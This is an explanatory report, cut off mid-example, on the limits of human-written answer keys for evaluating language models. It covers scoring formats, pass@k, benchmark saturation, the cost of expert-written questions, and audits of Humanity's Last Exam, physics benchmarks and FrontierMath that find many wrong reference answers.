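# Limits of human-written answers for evaluating language models

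## How is a language model scored against human-written answers?

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers and outside researchers use benchmarks to measure what these models can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. Most benchmarks work like school exams. People write questions and the correct answers, the model responds without access to those answers, and a grader (a person, a simple program or another language model) decides which responses count as correct. Each correct answer written by people is called a reference answer, and the full set is the answer key. The score is usually the percentage of responses marked correct.

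Scoring models against human answers is older than language models. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* gives the example of fraud detection, where analysts label a batch of transactions as fraudulent or not, a model labels the same batch, and the developer counts how often the two agree. Because the developer compares the model's predictions with the analysts' labels, the analysts don't have to check every new prediction themselves.

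### One question from start to finish

The benchmark PHYBench contains a problem about four identical balls, each of weight P. Three of them touch one another on a smooth table, with a rope tied around them at the height of their centres, and the fourth rests on top. The task is to find the tension T in the rope. The reference answer is T = √6·P/18, or about 0.136P.

The top ball pushes each lower ball outward with a horizontal force of P/(3√2). The rope, under tension T, pulls each lower ball back with two forces, each at 30° to the line of the push, so 2T·cos 30° must equal P/(3√2). That gives T = P/(3√6), which is the reference answer written another way.

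To test a model, an evaluator sends it each question, normally with instructions about how to lay out the response. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts, Phan, Gatti and colleagues tell the model to give an explanation, then the answer, then a confidence between 0% and 100%. The grading software then has to find the final answer in the response, and the simplest method is to search for an agreed phrase such as "Final answer:". If the phrase is missing, the procedure in *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) looks for boxed expressions, numbers or concluding phrases. If it still finds nothing usable, it records an extraction failure, which lowers the accuracy figure as much as a wrong answer would.

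A grader then compares the model's answer with the key. On the rope problem, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol correctly answered P/(3√6), but PHYBench's own grader, a rule-based program that compares mathematical expressions, gave the answer zero. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) report the case in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, where physicists found it by checking the model's apparent failures by hand.

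The methods used to extract a model's answer and compare it with the reference can change scores substantially. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) scored 36 open models on 15 tasks, once with pattern-matching software and once with a language model as grader. The language model's verdicts agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. Meta's Llama-3 70B wrote over 60% of its mathematics answers in a form the software could not parse, and its measured accuracy was 30 points too low. Google's Gemma-3 27B followed the format almost perfectly on questions about a given passage, but its score was still nearly 29 points too low, largely because its answers were wordier than the reference answers.

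Many newer benchmarks therefore use a language model to compare the answers. The grader for *Humanity's Last Exam* receives the question, the response and the reference answer, and is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for any other answer. In *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of difficult mathematics by Son, Kim and colleagues, the grader receives only the two answers, without the question. Such a grader would have recognized the equivalent answers in the rope problem, but it cannot catch a mistake in the reference answer because it must treat that answer as correct.

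### Where people come in

People write the questions and the reference answers, and they judge the model's responses. Sometimes people also take the test so that their scores can be compared with the model's.

One person often does the first two jobs. Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* submitted each question with its answer and a written rationale, so a contributor who misunderstood the subject could get all three wrong. Other benchmarks reuse exam questions. For MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, students collected about 16,000 questions from free online sources, according to Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*.

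Few benchmarks have people judge a model's responses directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from conference papers of 2018 to 2024. Only 13.0% used human ratings for any part of the score, while 81.3% used exact matching against a key for at least part of it. Most of the human judging therefore happens once, when somebody decides the right answer before any model has responded. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 32.4% included a human baseline, meaning the score that a stated group of people reached under stated conditions.

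### The main answer formats

In multiple choice, the model picks from a list: "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere? (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) argon, (D) carbon dioxide." A program can grade the answer just by comparing letters, but the question writer has to come up with exactly one right option and several wrong ones whose wording doesn't reveal that they are wrong. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to find the right option with the question hidden. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with ten options per question, it reached 41%, where guessing gives 10%. The wording of the wrong options can therefore account for a good part of a score, though the result doesn't prove that ordinary scores depend on such clues, because a model that sees the question may not use them.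 Recognising an answer also looks like a doubtful substitute for producing one, since accuracy on a filtered set of graduate-level science questions fell by over 20% when models had to write the answer themselves.

Short-answer questions give the model no list of options. One question in *Humanity's Last Exam* asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About three quarters of that benchmark takes this form. The format assumes that the question has a single correct answer and that the grader will recognise it in any equivalent wording, but neither is guaranteed. When Chandak and colleagues removed the options from existing multiple-choice questions, they had to discard more than half of them, mostly because the question alone no longer made clear which answer the writer intended.

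Evaluators usually grade a model's code by running software tests on it. If the task is to write a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a test can check that it returns 5 for 15 and 20. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, built HumanEval this way, with 164 hand-written problems and an average of 7.7 tests for each. They used tests because two correct programs can look very different, so comparing a model's code with a reference program misses correct solutions. This method assumes that whoever wrote the tests thought of the inputs on which a faulty program would fail. HumanEval's original tests missed some of these inputs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports that nearly every model's score fell after HumanEval was given 80 times as many tests and some faulty reference solutions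 were repaired.

Longer answers need a rubric, a list of criteria that experts write and a marker checks one at a time. Suppose the task is to explain why a patient should not combine two medicines, and the rubric requires the response to name the interaction, describe the danger and suggest an alternative. A response that does two of the three scores 67% if the score is the share of criteria met, and zero if a correct response must meet them all. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, defines both measures and uses the all-or-nothing one to report its results. With either measure, the rubric must list everything that matters, and two markers must be able to agree on whether a response meets a criterion.

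Pairwise preference does not use reference answers. A person reads two responses to the same request, such as a letter declining an invitation, and picks the better one. This assumes that readers can tell which is better and that their choices do not depend too much on who they are. Huyen cites a 2023 experiment on conversational tasks in which human judges agreed with one another 81% of the time. That may be good enough for a letter, but a reader comparing two long proofs in an unfamiliar field may judge style more than correctness.

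### Scoring several attempts

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Researchers therefore often run each question several times, and they report the results in two ways. Mean@k is the average accuracy over k attempts. Pass@k is the share of questions that the model solves in at least one of k attempts. With four questions and four attempts at each:

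| Question | Correct attempts | Accuracy | Solved at least once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 100% | yes |
| 2 | 2 of 4 | 50% | yes |
| 3 | 1 of 4 | 25% | yes |
| 4 | 0 of 4 | 0% | no |

Mean@4 is the average of the third column, 43.75%. Pass@4 is three questions out of four, 75%.

With few attempts, pass@k is a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues therefore generated more attempts than they needed (n = 200 per problem), counted the correct ones (c), and worked out how likely a random selection of k attempts is to include a correct one:

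pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over the questions,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For question 3 above, with n = 4, c = 1 and k = 2, this gives 1 − 3/6 = 50%. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.25)² = 43.75%, is biased. When k is 1 the formula reduces to c/n, plain average accuracy, which is why the results in *N-GRPO* (2026) list an average over 32 attempts under the heading "@1".

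The two measures can give very different scores. On the hardest part of *Soohak*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 30.4% by mean@3 and 44.1% by pass@3. Pass@k also gives credit for correct answers that a user may be unable to identify, since picking out the successful attempt requires the key. One model that Chen and colleagues tested solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt and 77.5% when they used the tests to select the best of 100. When they instead selected the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain depended on the tests. On multiple-choice questions, pass@k can be close to meaningless, because independent random guesses among four options give a pass@4 of 68%.

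### Three ways to lose a mark

The physicists working with Ansari and colleagues sorted apparent failures by cause, and the rope problem can illustrate all of the causes.

A key error is a wrong reference answer, or a question too ambiguous or incomplete to have a single answer. If the question writer had forgotten that the rope pulls each ball from two sides, the key would contain P/(3√2), about 0.236P. If the writer had left out the word "smooth", friction from the table could balance some of the outward push, and the question would not determine a single tension.

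A grader error occurs when the key is correct but the grader marks a correct response wrong or a wrong response correct. This happened with P/(3√6). Accepting 0.15P as close enough would also be a grader error.

A model error is a wrong response to a sound question with a correct reference answer, for instance 0.236P from a model that overlooked the second pull of the rope. If the question writer had made the same mistake, the reference answer would also be 0.236P, and the model's response would be marked correct.

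An ordinary accuracy figure does not distinguish wrong responses from correct ones marked wrong because the answer key or the grader was in error. Key and grader errors can account for most apparent failures. On three benchmarks drawn from public exercises, Ansari and colleagues traced 148 of 152 apparent failures to the key or the grader and four to the model, though they looked only at questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol was marked wrong on every attempt.

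### When the scores bunch at the top

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the highest attainable score that it no longer separates them. That maximum may be below 100%, because a model that answers every question correctly still loses marks wherever the answer key is wrong. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, where the top models are equally hard to tell apart but may still have room to improve. A benchmark is not necessarily saturated when models match the human score, because their scores can still differ clearly.

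Akhtar and colleagues measure how closely the top models' scores bunch together by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get R, then computing exp(−R²). This index is near 1 when noise could explain the whole gap. For a test of 400 questions with a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 93%, it is about 0.93, which they class as very high saturation. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. However, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the index treats a test of 400 questions as if it had only 20 (the square root). With the full 400, the same example drops to about 0.24, which counts as low. When they made that change across their whole sample, the ranking of benchmarks barely moved, but only 18.3% stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable, but the finding that nearly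 half of the benchmarks are saturated depends on a judgement call about how to adjust for test size.

Huyen names two conditions under which comparison with experts breaks down, and both now apply to a good deal of testing. First, expert judgement may be unavailable because experts are too expensive, too slow or out of reach. Even when an answer key exists, it may be wrong. After several rounds of review, Phan and colleagues still estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Second, models may become better than the experts at the task, which makes the human score less useful for comparison. MMLU's creators estimated expert-level accuracy at 89.8%, and by 2025 the leading models had passed 90%. Further gains above that level could mean that a model knows more than the experts did, or that it reproduces more of the mistakes in their answer key.

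## Why are expert answers scarce?

MMLU reused existing questions, so collecting its answers took little effort. Once the leading models did well on it, evaluators needed harder questions that were not in the models' training data, and specialists had to write them. Four benchmarks illustrate the work involved: GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; *Humanity's Last Exam*; FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems from the nonprofit Epoch AI; and *Soohak*.

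### Paying for questions that models fail

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan and colleagues wanted only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. Screening questions this way is called adversarial filtering. They logged over 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and the models answered about 13,000 questions wrongly. After two rounds of human review, 2,500 remained, or one for every 28 attempts, though some attempts were probably reworded versions of earlier ones.

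The prize pool was $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. At least 1,950 of the 2,500 questions therefore earned no money, and the only reward for them was co-authorship of the paper. Paying even $500 for every question would have cost $1.25 million.

*Soohak* drew on a pool of $260,000 to pay for every question it accepted through its main submission system, at $36 to $3,623 each depending on difficulty. Contributors told Son and colleagues that a single problem for the Challenge set, the hardest part, often took a day or more, while easier questions were much faster to write. The South Korean government supported the project with about $550,000, or roughly $480 for each of its 1,141 questions, 702 of which belong to an easier companion set. The headline figure of 439 tasks overstates the supply of hard answers, because only the 340 Challenge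 problems have an answer in the usual sense. The other 99 are rejected submissions that contain a flaw, and a model earns credit for pointing it out.

The highest published rate is for Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, Epoch AI offered $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, could not solve. At that rate, the 50 problems in the original Tier 4 would cost $375,000 in payments to writers alone. In May 2025, thirty mathematicians met in Berkeley for a weekend to finish the set. Epoch AI had asked participants to prepare a problem based on a technique from their own research. In two days they found ten problems that the model could not solve, or six person-days per problem, not counting preparation.

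Much of the work of writing hard problems produces nothing usable. At a meeting in Berkeley, Ken Ono, a mathematician at the University of Virginia, posed what he considered a good PhD-level open question in number theory, and o4-mini solved it in about ten minutes. Problems also have to get harder as models improve. One *Soohak* contributor recalled that in an earlier project in 2025, a single specialised paper could sometimes yield a hard problem. As models got better at finding papers, writers increasingly had to combine ideas from several.

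The question must also have a short answer that a grader can check. *Humanity's Last Exam* instructed its reviewers to give a score of zero to requests such as "Give a proof of...", although proofs are most of what research mathematicians produce. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post by someone who helped to select competition problems, describes creative problems with a numerical answer as surprisingly hard to write. This is the experience of one person and some colleagues, but it suggests that the format excludes much of what experts could contribute.

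### Few people can write them

*Humanity's Last Exam* had nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions, but its questions cover over a hundred subjects, so an even spread would give about ten people per subject. FrontierMath began with over 60 mathematicians, as InfoQ reported in *Epoch AI Unveils FrontierMath*. Scientific American describes the people able to write FrontierMath's Tier 4 questions as a small group worldwide.

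*Soohak* gives the best picture of who does the difficult work. Its abstract mentions 64 mathematicians, but the body of the paper lists 68 contributors to the Challenge set: 38 faculty members, 25 doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, and five younger medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Open calls brought in few people. The organisers had directly approached 72 of the 86 contributors whose questions came through the main submission system, by writing to mathematics departments and individual researchers.

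The five invited contributors who submitted the most questions were all students, and most of their 434 questions went into the easiest level. The five who earned the most were mainly faculty members, and they shared $68,000, mostly for Challenge problems. Nobody was in both groups. More students would therefore have meant more easy questions, but probably few additional hard ones. The Challenge problems have keywords such as "Richardson varieties" and "Barratt–Eccles operad", and a mathematics professor who works in another area may be no better able to write about these topics than a good student.

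### A second expert has to redo the work

Anyone who knows a little chemistry can quickly confirm that nitrogen makes up most of the atmosphere. It is much harder to confirm the answer to one of the *Soohak* Challenge problems. The task is to find the smallest number of standard four-dimensional building blocks that, joined together, can smoothly contain a particular three-dimensional space. The problem's author thought that published results were not enough to solve it, and that a solver would probably have to strengthen a known proof in a way that, as far as the author knew, nobody had published.

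A reviewer who can't look up the numerical answer to a topology question must either work through the topology, which takes the same rare skill and perhaps as much time as the author spent, or trust the author.

GPQA's builders paid for the work to be redone. Epoch AI describes GPQA Diamond, the benchmark's best-known part, as a higher-quality subset. According to Inside Job's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), it consists of 198 questions that both expert annotators in the field answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Agreement between experts who have each answered the question is much better evidence than a reviewer's approval, although two people with the same training can share a mistake, and on a multiple-choice question one of them may have guessed. The rule also excludes a sound question with a correct answer if it is too hard for one of the experts, so this kind of checking works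 least well for the most difficult questions.

*Humanity's Last Exam* mostly relied on each question's author to supply a correct answer. In the first round, reviewers with graduate degrees gave each question one to three reviews, each taking an estimated three to five minutes, and they did not have to verify the solution if that would take more than five minutes. In that time a reviewer can tell whether a question is clear and looks difficult, but often cannot tell whether the answer is right.

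Full checks came later and covered only samples of the questions. Students from leading American universities solved some questions from scratch, and expert reviewers audited two samples of 200 questions each before the final version. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something essential, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. Some questions also draw on a contributor's own experiments, so an outsider may find nothing in the literature to check them against. A second expert who disagrees with a question's author may therefore be wrong, and resolving the disagreement takes more expert time.

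Son and colleagues decided not to have other people solve every problem in *Soohak*, because independent solutions were often too difficult to get, especially for the Challenge problems. Two reviewers handled the submissions, and language models did part of the checking. If a model's answer matched the author's, that counted as evidence that the answer was correct. If the answers differed, the problem's author received the model's response and solved the problem again. But a problem from the main submission system could enter the Challenge set only if every large open model on the panel had failed it, so the hardest problems lacked this evidence by design.

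Another 112 Challenge problems came from a separate collection, ScienceBench. At least one model had solved each of these, and the checkers confirmed that the model and the author had used the same core ideas. This check is more informative, but it is possible only for problems that some model can already solve.

In FrontierMath, the expert time needed rises steeply with difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and that the hardest take several days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, experts can need weeks for a problem in that tier. The current version has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. If a second solution took four hours for each problem in Tiers 1–3 and two working weeks (80 hours) for each in Tier 4, checking would take 1,180 hours for Tiers 1–3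 and 3,440 for Tier 4. Tier 4 has about a seventh as many problems but would need almost three times the work, and fewer people could do it. These times are assumed, but any figures consistent with "hours" and "weeks" would give a similar result. Epoch AI eventually reviewed the whole collection, and in June 2026 it addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

### Secrecy limits who can help

Questions and answers published online can end up in the training data of later models, which may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Organisers therefore restrict who sees the questions. Writers of the Tier 4 questions signed a nondisclosure agreement and communicated only through the messaging app Signal, for fear that a language model might scan ordinary email.

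*Soohak*'s rules were stricter in some ways. Only the two reviewers could open a submission before its author agreed to include it, and the team deleted withdrawn submissions immediately. Contributors to the main system could not paste their questions into public chatbots. They also signed over all rights to accepted problems, so they could not publish those problems elsewhere.

These rules make the checking problem worse, because each extra reviewer could leak the question. Epoch AI has published only twelve of the FrontierMath problems. *Humanity's Last Exam*, by contrast, made its 2,500 questions public and kept a separate private set to detect models that had memorised the public ones. Publishing the questions made a public bug bounty possible. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) reports that the bounty ran until March 2025, after which the organisers removed the errors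 that readers had correctly reported and filled some of the gaps from a backup pool. However, anyone training a model can now read the public questions too.

Answers kept from the public are sometimes available to AI companies. OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems that form the core of FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI has access to the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI holds back for independent testing. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about this arrangement.

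### How long the questions last

GPQA, whose questions each took several experts to write and check, appeared in November 2023. By September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) listed it as an archived benchmark, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 95.45% and GPT-5.6 Sol second at 95.20%. On 198 questions, the top score corresponds to 189 correct answers and the lead to half a question. In under three years, the benchmark had stopped separating the best models.

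Models have more room to improve on *Humanity's Last Exam*. When the exam launched in January 2025, OpenAI's o1 led with 8.3%, and by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, which was close. Later in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 55.5% in tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. The highest result AI Stats lists for a model using tools is 64.7%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

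None of these scores is near 100%, but evaluators have started to replace the benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now classifies GPQA Diamond and the full *Humanity's Last Exam* as legacy evaluations, and its overall index instead uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions.

Models solved the most expensive questions fastest. Some months after the Berkeley meeting, GPT-5 Pro held the record on Tier 4 of FrontierMath with 13%. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on the corrected version by June 2026, which leaves about five problems unsolved. Part of the increase came from the corrections rather than from better models. Still, about thirteen months after mathematicians struggled to make Tier 4 hard enough, a model had nearly completed it.

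*Soohak*'s Challenge set was still difficult for the models in its first evaluation. The organisers collected the problems between August and December 2025 and scheduled their public release for late 2026, so outside mathematicians must wait about a year to check the answers.

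## How many expert-written answers turn out to be wrong?

Researchers found wrong answers in test sets well before specialists began writing graduate-level questions for language models. In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller examined ten widely used datasets, mostly labelled images and texts, and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they estimated at least 6%. Gema and colleagues later had people recheck 5,700 MMLU questions and published the result as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error, but the rate varied widely by subject and was 57% among the virology questions they examined.

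One might expect fewer errors when specialists write the answers and other specialists review them. Audits published since mid-2025 have mostly found more.

### Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used its agent Crow and independent specialists to check 321 text-only questions (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29% of the official answers, with a margin of 3.7 points either way, and supported about 50%. The other 20% or so were open to interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the company then released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

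A conflict with the literature doesn't prove an answer wrong, because papers can be mistaken and some contributors drew on their own experiments. Phan and colleagues found a lower rate than FutureHouse did, with experts disagreeing with 15.4% of the answers across the public questions and about 18% in a health-focused subset. The subset's rate rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule Phan and colleagues consider close to FutureHouse's. Much of the difference between the two audits may therefore come from how they counted. Flagging a question on one dissent can catch errors that would be missed if several dissenters were required, such as when only one reviewer knows the decisive paper, but it also counts that reviewer's mistakes.

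The broadest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists separately judged each question, its final answer and its worked solution. Several models also attempted the questions, and in-house experts weighed all the evidence. A question passed only if these experts had positive grounds to think that both it and its answer were sound. If a question failed but looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose one or combined them. The researchers attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought reviewers could settle what was correct.

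The team passed 668 questions (27%) unchanged and 1,143 (46%) after revision, and left 689 (28%) marked as uncertain. Not all of the other 73% had wrong answers. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not affect scoring, and others fixed notation. In computer science, 95% of the defects in the question text were errors of notation or terminology. The uncertain questions were those the team could not settle with the expertise it had.

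The score changes allow a better estimate. Zhai and colleagues report each model's gain on the whole text-only set and on just the questions whose text or answer they had changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the whole set and 38.04 on the changed questions. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed about the same, the changed questions make up 9.95/38.04, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So about a quarter of the text-only questions had a defect in the question or answer that the team could repair, and some of the uncertain questions are presumably defective too.

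GPT-5.2's score on the changed questions rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, and the other models gained between 30 and 40 points. Part of this gain may be an artefact, because models proposed some of the corrections and other models probably tend to reach the same answers. But experts made the final decisions, and the models still missed about half of these questions after the corrections.

Most of the physics answers that failed the first check were ultimately classified as uncertain rather than wrong. In the next audit, physicists reviewed many of the physics questions.

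### Six physics benchmarks

Ansari and colleagues, mainly at Yale University, recruited physics faculty and graduate researchers to review questions from six benchmarks. UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics consist largely of exercises and exam problems. Experts wrote the other three: HLE-Physics (the physics part of *Humanity's Last Exam*), CMT-Benchmark (50 questions on the theory of condensed matter, such as solids and liquids) and CritPt (70 research-style challenges). The audit covered only text-only questions with a definite final answer.

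The team first ran GPT-5.6-Sol on the three exercise-based benchmarks and HLE-Physics, and kept only the questions on which every attempt was marked wrong. The model had up to five attempts at each question in HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one in the other two benchmarks. This left 250 of the 502 questions. Doctoral students in physics then read each question, the reference answer, the model's response and an AI system's preliminary review, and decided whether the error was in the reference answer, the grading or the model's response.

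Two students each reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and chose the same label for 140 of them, or 71%. A third reviewer settled the other 56. In 34 of those, the students disagreed only about whether the answer key or the grader was at fault. In the other 22, or 11% of the 196 questions, they disagreed about whether the model was at fault.

For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, a single specialist instead reviewed each question, whether or not the model had answered it correctly, and was asked to outline a solution before reading the official one. CritPt's official answers are secret, so its reviewers had to derive their own. They covered 56 of the 70 challenges because the team lacked specialists for the others.

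The table gives the number of errors of each kind and GPT-5.6-Sol's scores before and after the corrections. All scores are mean@4 except CritPt's score before the corrections, which is a mean@5 that Artificial Analysis measured on all 70 challenges.

| Benchmark | Questions covered | Key errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
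| UGPhysics | 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 56 | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| Total | | 194 | 95 | 19 | | |

Of the 308 cases, 63% were key errors, 31% grader errors and 6% model errors. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the count includes defective questions even if the model was marked correct, while for the other benchmarks it includes only apparent failures. Without those two benchmarks, 250 cases remain, and the model was at fault in 12 of them, or about 5%.

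The share of all questions is more useful for estimating how many expert-written answers are wrong. The question or its answer was defective for 60% of the questions in CMT-Benchmark, 38% of the audited CritPt challenges, and at least 43% of the questions in HLE-Physics. The HLE-Physics figure is a minimum because nobody audited the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol was marked correct on, and a model can match a wrong reference answer.

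That 43% is nearly three times the disagreement rate that Phan and colleagues reported for the whole exam. Part of the difference may be due to the physicists' strictness, since they counted a question as defective if it left out an assumption that a solver could not infer with certainty. On 13 of the HLE-Physics questions, one reviewer blamed the answer key and another blamed the model. Even if all 13 were model errors, at least 73 of the 202 questions, or 36%, would still be defective.

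The corrected scores call for more caution than the error counts. In the first four benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues removed defective questions instead of repairing them. Reviewers had looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed, so removing some of them was almost certain to raise its score. Ansari and colleagues respond that the model had often solved the removed questions correctly but was marked wrong because the reference answer was wrong. On HLE-Physics, scores also rose by 29 points for Claude Fable 5 and 24 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the questions had not been selected for review based on those models' failures.

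CMT-Benchmark offers the cleanest comparison because the specialists repaired 29 of the 30 defective questions and dropped the other, and the same grader marked the responses before and after. Apart from random variation between runs, the rise from 61.0% to 87.2% therefore comes almost entirely from changes to the questions and reference answers. The comparison still depends on the judgement of one specialist per question.

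Some genuine model errors remained. One question asked for the sum of three symmetry factors, numbers that physicists use when counting diagrams of particle interactions. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals (1/48, 1/16 and 1/128) instead of the factors themselves.

### Why the CritPt score rose by 55 points

Repairs to the questions explain only a small part of the change on CritPt. Ansari and colleagues also scored GPT-5.6-Sol on the 56 audited challenges with their original wording, and it reached 82.6%. Repairing the questions and removing two challenges added about 5 points. The other 50 points are the difference between two evaluations of the same model, with the same reasoning setting, on the original questions.

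The choice of challenges can explain little of that gap. Even if GPT-5.6-Sol had failed all 14 challenges that the reviewers skipped, its 32.3% on the full 70 would correspond to only about 40% on the other 56. That leaves at least 42 points of the gap unexplained.

Access to tools could also explain part of the gap. In the Yale-led runs, GPT-5.6-Sol worked inside Codex and Fable 5 inside Claude Code, two coding agents that let a model run programs and use other tools. Artificial Analysis may not have allowed tools in its runs; Ansari and colleagues do not say. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools in the Yale-led runs, and its score still rose from 17.7% to 54.6%. That 37-point gain must have other causes, although the 54.6% figure includes the effect of the repairs.

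Most of the gap therefore probably comes from how the responses were graded. Artificial Analysis scored them against the official answers, while Ansari and colleagues used their reviewers' answers and a language model as grader. They suggest that grader errors like those on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics are a likely explanation. But wrong official answers would produce the same gap, and because those answers are secret, the reviewers could not tell whether an official answer was wrong or the grader had rejected a correct response.

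Anthropic separately audited CritPt and obtained expert corrections to 31 problem statements. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version, averaged over 16 attempts. This is close to the 87.5% from the Yale-led audit, but the model, corrections and grader all differed, so the similarity may be partly luck. Still, experts in both audits found that a large share of the problems needed correction.

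### FrontierMath

Errors also occur in mathematics, where disputed evidence should be less of a problem. All of FrontierMath's problems were peer reviewed. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about one problem in 20, a rate they called comparable to ImageNet's.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives 7% as the original estimate of the error rate, counting fatal ambiguities as well as faults in the answer key and the checking program. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems. Across all the runs Epoch AI had collected on Tiers 1–3, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and the article estimated that further attempts would raise this to 70% at most. It then allowed a cautious 10% for errors and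 concluded that about 20% of the problems were likely out of reach.

FrontierMath had far more errors than had been allowed for. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. After people checked the collection, Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June. It corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed five from Tiers 1–3 and seven from Tier 4. In total, the revision affected 147 of 350 problems, or 42%.

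The error rate was similar in Tiers 1–3 (43%) and Tier 4 (38%). But flawed problems could be fixed less often in Tier 4, where Epoch AI removed 14% of the problems, compared with under 2% in Tiers 1–3. One reason may be that few people can work out the correct answer to a Tier 4 problem. A flaw in a very intricate problem may also be harder to fix.

The early subsample may not represent the problems added after 2024, which could explain why the first estimate was so far off. A likelier explanation is that the second reviewers missed most of the errors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical, and a small error is easy to miss when reading someone else's long solution. If the reviewers did miss them, the early figure mainly counted the errors they noticed, and any estimate based on reading solutions without redoing them may have the same problem.

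The revision also changes how to interpret the 57% from October 2025. In Tiers 1–3, 172 of the 300 problems needed no correction, which is also 57%. The match may be partly coincidence, since some of the corrected problems may already have had a usable answer, and the models of 2025 surely failed some sound problems. But errors in the answer key probably explain at least some of the models' apparent limit. On version 2, all models scored higher, their ranking stayed similar, and Fable 5 solved 87% of Tiers 1–3.

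### What causes the errors

The simplest cause is a mistake in the author's own working. One question in HLE-Physics concerns two observers who see the same four stars. For the first observer, the angle between every pair of stars is the same. The second observer sees stars 1 and 2 at 90°, and star 3 at 135° to both. The task is to find (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄) for the second observer, where θ₁₄ is the angle between stars 1 and 4. In relativity, all observers agree on the value of

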